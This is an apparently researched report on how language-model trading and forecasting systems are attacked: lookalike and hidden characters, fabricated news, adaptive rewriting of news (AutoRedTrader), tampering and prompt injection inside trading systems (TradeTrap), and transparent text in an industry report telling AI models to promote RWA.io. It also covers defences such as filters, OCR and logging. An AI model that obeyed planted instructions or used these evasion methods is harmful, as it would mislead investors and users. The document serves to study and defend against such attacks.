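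A company with bad news has a clearer motive than the attacker in the experiment. If it replaced letters in its own name with lookalikes in a press release, a system like this one would miss the news, and investors who read the release would not notice the change. Rizvani and colleagues suggest that an accused publisher could claim an honest mistake, but that would be easier to believe about stray markup than about Cyrillic letters in an American company's name.

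### Cleaning the text before a model reads it

The researchers wrote a filter that converts the Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones before the matching step. It stopped every lookalike edit in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. The test was easy because the filter reverses the same list of swaps that the attack used.

A general filter is harder to build. Unicode's standard normalisation procedure merges different codings of the same character, but it doesn't change Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble, because they belong to a different alphabet. A firm therefore also needs a list of lookalike characters. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes one, and Boucher and colleagues used it to build their attacks.

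Some substitutions are hard to reverse safely even with such a list. An attacker could replace the "l" in "Google" with a vertical bar, but the filter can't turn every bar into an "l" because genuine headlines use the bar as a separator. Rizvani and colleagues found one with a bar between "J.P. Morgan" and "Software".

For an English-language feed, flagging unusual letters may be better than repairing them. Cyrillic letters rarely belong in an English headline, so a firm could have a person review any headline that contains them. The firm should check for Cyrillic letters anywhere in the headline, not only in words that mix alphabets, because an attacker may be able to write a short ticker symbol entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

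The other invisible edits are easier to remove. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) treats removing invisible characters as a simple preparatory step. For reordered letters, Boucher and colleagues recommend applying the display rules first, so that the program receives the letters in the order a person sees. They suggest handling deletion characters the same way or raising a warning, because few applications need them.

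Hidden text needs a different remedy, which is to read only what the browser displays. Some standard functions do this and leave out passages marked as hidden. They can still return text that nobody can read, because the browser counts text as displayed even when the page shrinks it to zero size or prints it in almost the same colour as the background.

A stricter method is to turn the text into an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR). Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each kind of edit. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalike letters. But OCR sometimes misreads normal text, and the model's translation score on unaltered sentences fell by 6.2%. In financial news, a misread digit could make a small loss look like a large one. Rizvani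 and colleagues cite later research that found OCR not very reliable as a defence.

The OCR test used plain sentences, not web pages. To remove hidden passages, a firm would have to open each page in a browser and capture an image of it. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that vendors store both the original code and the displayed version of each headline, so that anyone can compare them later. A difference doesn't prove tampering. *How do I create a hidden fact?*, a guide from the filing-software maker Novaworks, describes legitimate reasons for including hidden data in company reports. A system that reads headlines, however, loses nothing by ignoring words that readers can't see.

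Rizvani and colleagues argue that a fund would struggle to notice the attacks afterwards because it would still be making a profit. But a firm that counted the headlines its system couldn't match to a company would have noticed the lookalike attack immediately. The test system requests headlines by company and normally fails to match about one in ten. If the failures were independent, all nine Nvidia headlines would go unmatched by chance about once in a billion such days. The count would be much less useful on a day with one headline, and it wouldn't reveal hidden text, which doesn't affect matching.

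Firms can also try the edits on their own systems with garak, a tool for testing language models that includes all four kinds from *Bad Characters*. Since no filter covers every variation, Rizvani and colleagues recommend combining filters with a model that can raise an alarm or block a trade when a headline looks suspicious. They also want vendors to disclose how they clean text and to record the source and retrieval time of every headline. Those records would also help a fund trace false stories written in ordinary letters.

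## False and slanted news given to language-model traders

Attackers can mislead a language-model trader with false news, which is simpler than using lookalike letters or hidden text. A believable false report of a chief executive's arrest, for example, requires no odd characters, synonym substitutions or access to the model. A model that interprets the report correctly and treats it as true will probably sell the company's shares.

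*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena, October 2026) includes the prompt of the trader it attacks, and those instructions make the trader vulnerable to false news. At the middle risk setting, the prompt tells the model to buy or sell when the price trend and either a technical indicator or the news support the trade. It doesn't tell the model to check whether a report is true, and the model has no tools for checking. Prompt injection has to make a model disobey its operator, but a fabricated news item, which states something false and gives no instructions, only has to look like the news the operator told the model to use.

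Small investors can already let such models trade for them. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts.

### The trader and the measure of success

The trader is about 130 lines of code and calls GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, once per decision. The model receives a stock's price, its moving averages and other technical indicators, the trader's cash and current position, and a block of news. Its instructions are to follow the trend by leaning towards buying when the price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below. It returns an action, a number of shares and the prices at which to close the trade. The attacker in this study can only post in public, so Wang and Saxena added each false item to the existing news and changed nothing else.

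They first recorded the trader's decision without the false item. They then added the item, ran the trader R times and calculated

success rate = (1/R) × number of runs whose decision differed from the original

The main test used ten runs (R = 10). A decision consists of an action and a number of shares, and the success rate is the percentage of runs in which either one changes. If "hold" becomes "sell" in seven of the ten runs, for example, the success rate is 70%. Any change counts, including one the attacker wouldn't want. The action changed in 95% of the successful runs, and in the rest the order grew or shrank by at least 67 shares.

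The attacked runs had a little randomness in the model's choice of words, whereas the original decisions had none. To see whether randomness alone could change a decision, the researchers ran the model ten times on each of the 15 stocks with the randomness but without false news. None of the 150 decisions changed.

This null control doesn't measure the effect of adding harmless text, which can be large. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested language models that read news and estimate the probability of future events. Adding five neutral articles moved the estimates across the 50% line on 17% to 32% of the relevant questions, depending on the model and the direction. Wang and Saxena didn't test neutral headlines. But alarming text had little or no effect in some of their other tests, so extra text alone can't explain most of their successes.

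The study includes about 10,000 decisions, but that number overstates the evidence. The main test covered 15 American stocks on a single trading day, and a second test, on types of event, used the next trading day. Repeated runs also gave nearly identical results. For three of the stocks, the success rate was exactly 40%, as it would be if ten of the 25 false texts always worked and the other 15 never did. The main comparison therefore rests on closer to 15 cases than thousands, and another day could give noticeably different rates.

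### False reports compared with planted instructions

The table shows the average success rate of each kind of text. The first five kinds give the trader false or slanted information, and the last four are prompt injections.

| Text added to the news | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| False panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
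| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Optimistic or pessimistic mood without facts | 50.7% |
| **All false or slanted information** | **61.7%** |
| Claim of authority over the trader | 22.8% |
| Order to change its instructions | 16.9% |
| Order to break its trading rules | 8.9% |
| Order to misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| **All prompt injections** | **13.8%** |

Two false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. With 15 stocks as the sample, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 78% to 100%.

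Wang and Saxena conclude that a trader with a fixed goal will accept false evidence but won't drop the goal when instructed to in a text. The gap between the two kinds of attack is large enough to support this for the generic instructions they tried. Some of those instructions order the trader to misuse tools, which can't work because it has none. Excluding them raises the average for prompt injection to 16.2% and narrows the gap slightly. An attacker who refined the instructions might also do better.

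Two stocks, Amazon and Nebius, accounted for about half of the successful injections. On these stocks, injected instructions changed more than 50% of decisions, and false information succeeded more than 80% of the time. The trader's decisions about them were probably so close that almost any text could change them, as seemed to be the case for many of FinLSTM's forecasts in the quoted-tweet experiment.

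The test conditions may also have affected the gap. The researchers placed the added text under a label that marked it as adversarial, which no real feed would do. When they removed the label and put the item at the top of the news, a selection of 12 false event reports changed 60% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions on three stocks, up from 34%. The 62% figure is therefore probably too low for a realistic attack. They didn't test planted instructions this way, and removing the label might increase their effect as much. The two categories also overlap a little, because the texts with one-sided evidence told the trader to consider only that evidence.

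The researchers added between 12 and 240 other headlines for three stocks, and one false report still changed the decision in all 60 runs. A system that averages sentiment scores would hardly have reacted, but a language-model trader can give one report more weight than all the others, which is sensible when the report is true. The extra headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false report. A genuine article in which the company denied the arrest would be a harder test.

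### How the trader's existing plan affects the result

Without false news, the trader would have bought five of the 15 stocks and done nothing about the other ten. False information changed the decisions to buy 48% of the time and the decisions to do nothing 68% of the time. The difference was greatest for the false panels of indicators, which changed the decisions to buy only 12% of the time and the decisions to do nothing 91% of the time.

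Much of the apparent resistance in the 12% result comes from how success is defined. Wang and Saxena describe these panels as signals to buy, and a trader that already plans to buy will usually still do so after a recommendation to buy, whether or not the recommendation influences it. False reports of specific events, many of them very bad news, reversed every planned purchase and changed 69% of the other decisions.

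The same problem affects a test on shares that the trader already owned, where no attack succeeded because the trader was going to sell anyway. Some attacks counted as successes may also have no effect on trades. The prompt describes selling as a way to close a position, so a change from "hold" to "sell" would do nothing in an account with no shares, unless the operator's system treats it as a short sale.

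The attacks' success rate varied more between stocks than between techniques, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The trader had planned to leave both stocks alone, so its plan can't fully explain the variation. Success also depended on the trader's risk setting. In a test on five stocks, the success rate averaged 70% at the aggressive setting, 55% at the middle one and 28% at the conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks that the trader had planned to leave alone, but it gave no protection for the two it had planned to buy, where false news still led it to abandon the purchases.

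### Which false events changed its decisions

In the second test, the researchers used 22 false reports of events, in seven groups. They ran each report three times on every stock.

| Group | Average | Most effective report | Least effective report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% | Export controls, 87% | Securities investigation, 29% |
| Management and insiders | 64% | Insider buying shares, 78% | Finance chief's sudden exit, 44% |
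| Corporate actions | 58% | Friendly takeover, 78% | Blocked merger, 40% |
| Options trading | 54% | Unusual buying of options, 73% | Possible price spike, 36% |
| The economy | 49% | Inflation surprise, 49% | (only one report) |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% | Better profits than expected, 71% | Worse profits than expected, 22% |
| Market mood | 26% | Optimistic, 29% | Pessimistic, 22% |

When a decision changed, it moved in the attacker's intended direction 87% of the time. Most of the exceptions were planned purchases that bad news cancelled without producing a sale. Good news generally worked better than the matching bad news, probably because the trader owned nothing in these tests rather than because it was biased toward good news. It could buy in response to good news but often had no action to take in response to bad news.

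Wang and Saxena suggest that the trader gives too much weight to clear-cut events that depend on regulators or auditors. But two of the four reports in the top group were about the American drug regulator approving or rejecting a new medicine, and none of the 15 companies traded, which include Exxon Mobil, Netflix and Dell, is a drug company. The false approvals still changed 80% of decisions and the false rejections 71%. Without these two reports, the group's average would be 58%, the same as for corporate actions.

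These results are more troubling than the group averages because the trader acted on many reports that were implausible given the company's line of business. A human analyst might believe a report of an arrest at Netflix, but would surely question one that Netflix had won approval for a drug.

False reports about a different company changed only 7% of the trader's decisions. All of these changes came from four of the 18 pairs of companies the researchers tested. False news about Apple, Tesla or Amazon sometimes changed the decision on Nvidia, and false news about Amazon sometimes changed the decision on Alphabet. An attacker would therefore have to write a separate item for each company. The result is also some of the best evidence that the trader responds to an item's claims and not just to alarming text.

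### The same claim without its source

The wording test changed one feature at a time in five false news items, each about one stock, and ran each version five times. The item about a chief executive's arrest worked every time in its original form, but never when either its source or its urgent wording was removed. Describing a report as unconfirmed reduced the success rate by 60% to 80%, while changing its length had little effect. Because repeated runs were almost identical, the fall from 100% to 0% is effectively a single result for one claim about one company.

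Wang and Saxena take it as a sign that the trader follows the surface marks of credibility and not the evidence. Their other results give this some support, because a trader that weighed evidence would have doubted the drug approvals. *Trust, but Don't Verify* supports it too. In that study, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six language models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They measured how far a model sided with one of the sources:

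preference = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. A model that answers 55% has moved 27 of the 33 points toward the analyst's figure, which gives it a preference of 0.82. The analyst also gave a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for the size of the survey. The models nearly always noticed this problem when they reviewed the claim on its own. But in the discussion, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. One model called the margin suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

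The trader may instead have been right to discount an unsourced claim, because wording carries information about accuracy. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, found that less accurate newspaper stories about possible mergers used more ambiguous language. Roush (2014), in *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat*, reports that only 167 of the 501 rumours in Ahern and Sosyura's research led to an offer within a year, and that the accurate stories were more likely to mention a price and possible bidders.

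A calculation with invented rates shows how much a source could reasonably matter. Suppose one report in three is true, and that 80% of true reports but only 20% of false ones name a source. Bayes' rule then gives

- with a source: (1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 67%
- without a source: (1/3 × 0.2) / (1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.8) = 11%

as the probability that the report is true. A trader that sells only when a report is more likely true than false would act on the first and ignore the second. A fall from 100% to 0% is exactly what such a trader would show. The size of the fall also says little about how strongly the source affected the model, because a change in its belief from 55% to 45% would have the same result.

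Some of the edits also changed the content of the news. Wang and Saxena say the claim stayed identical, but one of the phrases they count as a source mentions a trading halt, a separate event that matters to investors in itself. The phrases they count as urgent include "this morning", without which the arrest could be old news that the share price already reflects.

An attacker can easily add a source to a false report, which weakens this defence of the trader. If false reports named sources as often as true ones, the probability in the example would be 33% whether or not a report named one. Relying on the source may therefore work well in an honest feed but badly when attackers contribute to it.

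Studies of other models give mixed evidence on whether a source's identity matters. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting facts. All the models preferred a fact with a source to one without, and 11 of them preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. Lu and Zhang found that the publisher's name had no effect. Planted articles moved a model's forecasts by 0.21 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. However, their model summarises the articles before it makes a forecast, so the summaries may have omitted the publisher's name.

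### A test that would separate the two explanations

A better experiment would keep every word of the report the same and change only how reliable its source has been. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used this design on 13 models, though not for trading. Two sources disagree, one supporting answer A and the other answer B, and the model can see how often each has been right before. The researchers then swap the two records and calculate

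effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source does

The effect ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points across the 13 models. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model, identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet its answers didn't change at all when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, could also identify the better source, but its effect was only 6.3 points. A model may therefore be able to identify the more reliable source without giving it more weight in its answers. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the models tested, and the results vary too much to predict how it would do.

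To test the trader, the researchers could attribute an urgent report of an arrest to an outlet with a good record, then to one with a poor record. A trader that weighs reliability would act on the first report and be more cautious about the second, while one that responds only to how a report sounds would treat them alike. The researchers could also attribute the report to an official-sounding body that would have no way of knowing about the arrest. The trader should also state the probability that the report is true, because that figure would show changes in belief too small to change its decision to buy, sell or hold.

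### Edited Bitcoin news in AutoRedTrader

The researchers in this study wrote short false reports and never adjusted them to the trader's responses. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a program that rewrites genuine news and learns which changes work. The program targets a trader that stores news in a memory and retrieves relevant items before deciding whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin.

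The program can change an item's tone, figures, stated cause, time period, financial terms or subject, or reverse its meaning. One filter checks that the result is still similar to the original, and another that a detector doesn't flag it as misinformation. If the detector does flag it, the program rewrites the item in a journalistic or academic style. The program also keeps count of the changes that have altered the trader's decisions and uses them more often:

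weight of a type of change = 1 + α × number of past successes

The chance of choosing a type is proportional to its weight. If α is 1, a type that has worked three times is four times as likely to be chosen as one that has never worked. To tell whether a type worked, the attacker must see the trader's decisions and know what they would have been without the attack.

The test covered 60 days in March and April 2023. The table compares AutoRedTrader with three general-purpose methods that the researchers adapted to financial news. The published success rates correspond to whole numbers of days.

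| Method | False share of the news retrieved | Days with a changed decision | Trader's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 23.5% |
| LIFE | 73% | 9 (15.00%) | 39.9% |
| Pliny | 35% | 10 (16.67%) | 52.7% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 44% | 13 (21.67%) | 44.2% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 (26.67%) | 22.3% |

AutoRedTrader beat the next-best method by three days, too few to establish that it is better. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many decisions would change if they ran the trader twice without false news. Because the trader has a memory, one changed decision could lead to others, so the 16 days aren't independent successes. The other three attacks raised the trader's return considerably, so changed decisions were often not harmful.

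One part of the attack program also writes psychological biases, such as overconfidence or a fear of losses, into the trader's own instructions, which someone who can only publish articles couldn't do. Without that part, the attack still changed decisions on 14 days, so most of its effect came from its other parts. When the researchers gave the trader a summary of recent price movements and what had followed similar movements in the past, the full attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16.

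The difference between the 26.67% and the 62% from *Fake News, Real Crashes* isn't evidence that simple fabrications work better than careful edits, because one study covers only Bitcoin over 60 days and the other covers 15 stocks on one day. Bitcoin also has no chief executive, so some of the most effective kinds of false report, such as an executive's arrest, can't be used.

### Tampering inside the system in TradeTrap

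In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker access to the trading system itself. They tested two trader designs over one month, each with $5,000 and a choice of about 100 American stocks. The adaptive trader chooses its own tools and steps, while the procedural trader always follows the same sequence. They measured returns and risk instead of the share of decisions that changed.

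Their test with fabricated news most resembles those in the other two studies. They replaced the news and social media posts about certain stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs but left the prices unchanged. The adaptive trader earned 11.59% with genuine news, 5.26% with false news, and 7.81% with no added news. The procedural trader earned 5.83% under the same attack. They describe this as close to its normal result, but elsewhere in the paper they report returns of 0.91% and 0.99% for it without an attack. Either the conditions differed or the false news helped, so this comparison can't establish that a fixed sequence of steps protects a trader.

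The most damaging attack in *TradeTrap* altered the procedural trader's record of its holdings, rather than its news, so that it always seemed to own shares. The trader kept selling shares it didn't have and lost 61% of its money as the market rose. The same kind of tampering made the adaptive trader's record always show that it didn't own a certain stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose to 9.83% because the stock's price happened to go up.

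Yan and colleagues also found prompt injection far more effective than Wang and Saxena did. It cut the adaptive trader's return from 7.81% to 0.89% and increased its trades from 47 to 391. But Yan and colleagues rewrote the operator's prompt to reverse the trader's expectations, whereas Wang and Saxena added instructions to the news. A model that ignores an order in a news item may still follow it in the operator's prompt, so the two results are compatible. Only Wang and Saxena's result is relevant to an attacker who can only post.

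### How small these changes are

A false report of about 30 words adds little text to a feed with hundreds of headlines but changes its meaning considerably. A model that treats the report as true and sells hasn't misinterpreted the text, so the report's 100% success is weak evidence that language models do so.

Some less dramatic results are better evidence of a fault in the model, because they came from texts that should not have persuaded a competent analyst to trade. The prompt contained the genuine indicators as well as the false panels, so a careful reader would have noticed any conflict between them. The texts about market mood contained no specific facts, yet they changed half of the decisions in the main test.

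AutoRedTrader's edits range from a change of tone to a complete reversal of the news. Like the similarity checks on paraphrases, the program's filter can't reliably distinguish tone changes from reversals, and the published procedure doesn't measure similarity again after the final rewrite. The paper reports only the total success rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 changed decisions came from edits that didn't change the facts.

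Only the wording test resembles the earlier experiments with single words. The unsourced report of the arrest never worked, but adding a few words to attribute it to a source made it work every time. Whether that edit preserves the meaning depends on how a competent reader would interpret the source, and nobody has asked human investors to judge the two versions.

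## Company filings and reports written for machine readers

A company reporting its own results is liable for false statements, so it has less freedom than a stranger who posts a false report. Its figures and events have to be true, but it can choose the wording, order and emphasis, and it knows that programs will read what it writes.

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that companies adjust their wording for machine readers. Its main test uses the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's list of negative financial words. If companies were writing for machines, those with the most machine readers should have started avoiding the listed words after that date.

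### Counting machine readers

The 2003 to mid-2017 logs of EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, show which internet address downloaded each company report and when. Cao and colleagues classified an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded reports by more than 50 companies. They counted only downloads in the first week after a report appeared. Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total.

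A program may download a report without analysing it, so these numbers are an upper limit on machine reading. Much of that reading was probably for trading. Five of the ten largest machine downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The first trade in what proved to be the profitable direction also came 13 to 22 seconds earlier for each standard deviation increase in a report's expected machine downloads.

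The researchers estimated how many machines would read a company's next report by taking the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. This measure uses only past data, so the wording of the new report can't affect it. Companies with more machine readers also made their reports easier for programs to process, for example by separating tables clearly from text, which helps readers without misleading them.

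### Fewer listed words after 2011

The older Harvard list of negative words served as a comparison. If companies were simply becoming more cheerful, words on both lists should have become rarer. If they were reacting to the new list, only its words should have. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

share of negative words = β₁ × (machine downloads × after 2011) + β₂ × machine downloads + other factors

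The variable "after 2011" is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for those before 2011. β₁ measures the extra change at companies with many machine readers. The other factors include downloads by people, company size, profitability and the year.

After 2011, each one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with an additional fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of words on the Loughran-McDonald list. The average share was 1.63%, so a 10,000-word report would have about 10 fewer listed words out of 163. Cao and colleagues describe this as about 5% of the average, though it is closer to 6%. The share of words on the older Harvard list did not fall, and it rose in one version of the test, which is consistent with writers replacing words on the newer list with synonyms from the Harvard list.

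Companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends until 2011, then diverged. The date is slightly imprecise because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, but other researchers had cited it only ten times before 2011.

The change is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations, and would rarely make a bad year look like a good one. Some of it could also be innocent, because "restructuring", "restatement" and "misstatement" were among the words whose use fell most, and companies may have had fewer such events after the financial crisis. The main result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restructurings, restatements and forced departures of chief executives.

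### Whether companies did it on purpose

The study measures wording and readership and can't show what the writers intended, but two of its comparisons suggest deliberate choices. Companies that were about to raise a lot of money cut the listed words more, and companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. Cao and colleagues also cite Luke Ellis, then head of the investment firm Man Group, who said he had taken coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

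Avoiding a word isn't necessarily deceptive, since a synonym can give a human reader the same information. But a word list can miss the synonym, a weakness that GPT-3's rewrites exploited and that companies may also be using. The listed words became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011, possibly because companies avoided them or because investors were trading on a signal that was now widely known.

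A follow-up test compared annual reports from before and after Google released BERT in 2018. Companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI had fewer negative sentences in their reports after the release, as classified by a version of FinBERT. This evidence is weaker, partly because the researchers left out 2018 and their data ended in 2019, which left only one year of reports after the release. The FinBERT they used also dates from 2020, so companies can't have tested their 2019 drafts on it. They may just have written more positively, which any competent model would detect.

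### From word lists to language models

Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) states that some companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, but it names no such company and gives no example. There appears to be no large study of this kind of drafting comparable to the one on word lists. Such a study would be hard to do because language models have no published list of negative words, so researchers have no clear date or set of words to test.

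The best-documented way companies adapt reports for machine readers is by changing the format. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,500 questions about 20 listed European companies. ChatGPT cited companies with web-based annual reports 3.05 times as often as those that relied mainly on PDFs. Its answers were accurate 71% of the time for the first group and 54% for the second. A program can read a table on a web page directly but often has to reconstruct one from a PDF.

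The article's author runs nexxar, which was a partner in the study and has a commercial interest in digital reports. Companies that pay for web-based reports may also be larger or better covered elsewhere, which would make questions about them easier to answer. A fairer test would use the same report in both formats.

Companies also use language models to write parts of their earnings calls. *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, reports that these parts were more positive than the rest. But managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less machine-written text, so its positive tone is poor evidence of manipulation and may just be how the models write.

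A company can also leave information out. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a theoretical model in which AI makes companies more likely to withhold information they aren't obliged to publish. If a language model sometimes invents facts, an investor can't easily tell whether information is missing from its answer because the company withheld it. Unlike attacks on wording, withholding information leaves no text for a better classifier to interpret.

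### Hidden instructions

There appears to be no documented case of a securities filing or earnings release containing hidden instructions to a language model. The nearest example is an industry report on tokenised bank deposits, published by the company RWA.io. Turrin, in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits Report*, describes transparent text on two of its pages with instructions for AI models to present RWA.io as the leading platform. RWA.io's chief executive said the company hadn't known about the text, and Turrin suspects an outside agency that formatted the report of adding it.

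Turrin gave the report to four chatbots and asked which was the leading platform. Three named RWA.io, though one of them, Claude, also warned about the hidden instructions. The question closely matched the hidden text, and Turrin didn't test the report without it. A chatbot might have named RWA.io anyway, since it had published the report.

Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes a similar attempt in a Connecticut lawsuit, in which someone without a lawyer hid instructions in tiny white text in a court document. In both cases, a person found the hidden text. A company that tried this on EDGAR would take a large risk, because the filing would stay public under its name and anyone could extract the text.

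### The same facts in a different tone

A language model's judgement can change with the wording even when the facts stay the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions, wording each probability neutrally, as a gain, and as a loss. For example, a 70% chance of approval is also a 30% chance of rejection. The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 sets of answers (32%).

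Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 42 were between "yes" and "no". In 1,982 cases the loss wording produced a more cautious answer than the gain wording, either "uncertain" instead of "yes" or "no" instead of "uncertain". Answers changed much less often when the same wording was repeated, so chance can't explain the effect. The questions weren't about company filings, but companies could word many of the risks in their filings as either gains or losses.

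The order of paragraphs can also affect how a language model judges a filing. Bradford Levy, who teaches at the University of Chicago, told Bloomberg Government that students in one of his classes try to get a better verdict from a model by rearranging the paragraphs of an annual report while leaving the content unchanged. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. The exercise has no published success rates, but a company could legally do the same wherever the rules leave the order open. *Fake News, Real Crashes* also cites a study in which language models that set prices made different decisions when only the number format, the order of competitors or the commentary changed.

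It would be wrong to conclude that a good model should ignore tone, because tone can carry real information. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, tried to separate the useful part from the rest. The data were 35,203 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present annual results to investors. Matera trained one model to predict human analysts' earnings forecasts from a transcript and another to predict the earnings that followed. A language model then rewrote the executives' remarks to be, say, more optimistic or more uncertain, while keeping the numbers the same. For each model, the effect of a rewrite is

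effect = prediction from the rewritten remarks − prediction from the original remarks

If the rewrite changes the predicted analyst forecasts more than the predicted earnings, analysts overreact to that kind of language. More optimistic remarks raised the predicted forecasts by 34.88 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price, but the predicted earnings by only 25.76. More uncertain remarks lowered the forecasts by 9.22 basis points and the earnings by 41.09, which suggests that analysts underreact to uncertainty. The exact sizes need some caution because three pairs of figures for different kinds of language match to two decimal places, apart from a sign.

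The experiment also shows why tone is hard to use safely. Optimistic remarks predict higher earnings because executives who expect good results tend to sound optimistic. If a company makes its remarks more optimistic just to influence a model, its expected earnings haven't changed, so the whole 35 cents is an error. A model that has learned to use honest tone well can therefore still be misled by deliberate changes in tone.

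Matera's models use FinBERT to process the transcripts, so these numbers don't measure how a language-model analyst would react. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) comes closer to testing this, but it keeps the filing fixed and changes the user information given to the model. The missing experiment would give language models versions of real filings that differ in tone and order, then compare the models' judgements with what happened to the companies.

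### Articles planted for models that search

Many language-model analysts search for sources themselves, so outsiders can influence what they read. Lu and Zhang studied this using 500 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Their forecaster wrote search queries, retrieved the 20 closest articles, and summarised those it rated most relevant. It then made five forecasts and used the median.

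The attacker could only publish articles. One machine-written article per question moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, five articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. Neutral articles also moved some forecasts across that line, so the false content accounts for only part of the effect. In one case, five articles about missing reserves raised the estimated chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95%.

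The planted articles did well in the search because the attacker had tailored them to the question. The forecaster rated their relevance at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. A version with a stricter relevance filter was slightly easier to mislead, because the filter removed more genuine articles than planted ones. Of the 5 articles the stricter filter kept, 3.7 were planted, compared with 4.1 of the 10 kept by the more lenient one.

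These forecasters were small, weak models. Even without an attack, their errors were larger than if they had given every question a 15% chance. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, repeated the attack on five stronger models, using 183 questions about share returns and 308 from prediction markets. Each false article about a share reported an invented event but gave no price or forecast, so the model had to infer which way the share would move.

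When the researchers gave the model the false article, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted the article. When they reran the model without the article, it reversed 17%. The false article changed 64% of decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 22%, so most of the effect came from the false article's claims.

The attack also depends on the forecaster retrieving the article. A forecaster that searched once retrieved it in at most 15% of runs on the share questions, depending on the search method. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two commercial forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These run many searches, and at least one search found the article in about 90% of runs. One of them, the AIA Forecaster, reversed 33% of opposing forecasts, the same rate as the single-search system. Most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals came from the article,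 whereas most of the single-search system's happened by chance, because it rarely saw the article.

Describing the same event from four angles raised the share of runs in which the single-search system found an article from 25% to 59%, while publishing more copies hardly helped the attacker. A company could use this method without lying, by publishing several true but flattering accounts of the same results. Those accounts would have a good chance of being read, since 85% of the sources ChatGPT cited in the European study were companies' own content, according to USTP's *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*. Nobody seems to have measured how far true articles written for this purpose would move a forecast.

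### What length, figures and cross-checks protect

Planted text has less effect in a longer document, just as a single changed word has less effect on a score based on word counts. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a false article changed 60% of decisions when it was one of five passages and 39% to 46% when it was one of about 22. The effect fell proportionally less than the false article's share of the passages.

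That protection depends on the model reading the whole document. Zhang and Stadie's basic forecasters read five passages of up to 220 words each, or 1,100 words at most. A model that read a 50,000-word annual report this way would see about 2% of it, and the company could influence which 2% through its headings and summaries. American annual reports grew fivefold between 2005 and 2017, according to research cited by Cao and colleagues. The evidence is unsettled on whether summarizing the reports would solve this problem. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), an early study of summaries written by GPT-3.5, was withdrawn after one of its authors couldn't replicate key results.

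A company's tone can't change its figures, and falsifying them is illegal. A model can also convert figures to a standard form before judging them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, converting the probabilities this way cut the share of changed recommendations from 34% to 7%. A model could do the same with growth rates and profit margins. The method fails if the program misreads a table or if the company expressed the important news only in words.

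A false figure outside the filing is harder to catch. Zhang and Stadie tested a filter that uses a language model to remove articles that look fabricated. It removed articles about invented events but let through genuine articles with one altered figure. An analyst could catch such a change to a company's reported results by comparing the article with the filing on EDGAR, because the filing's source is certain.

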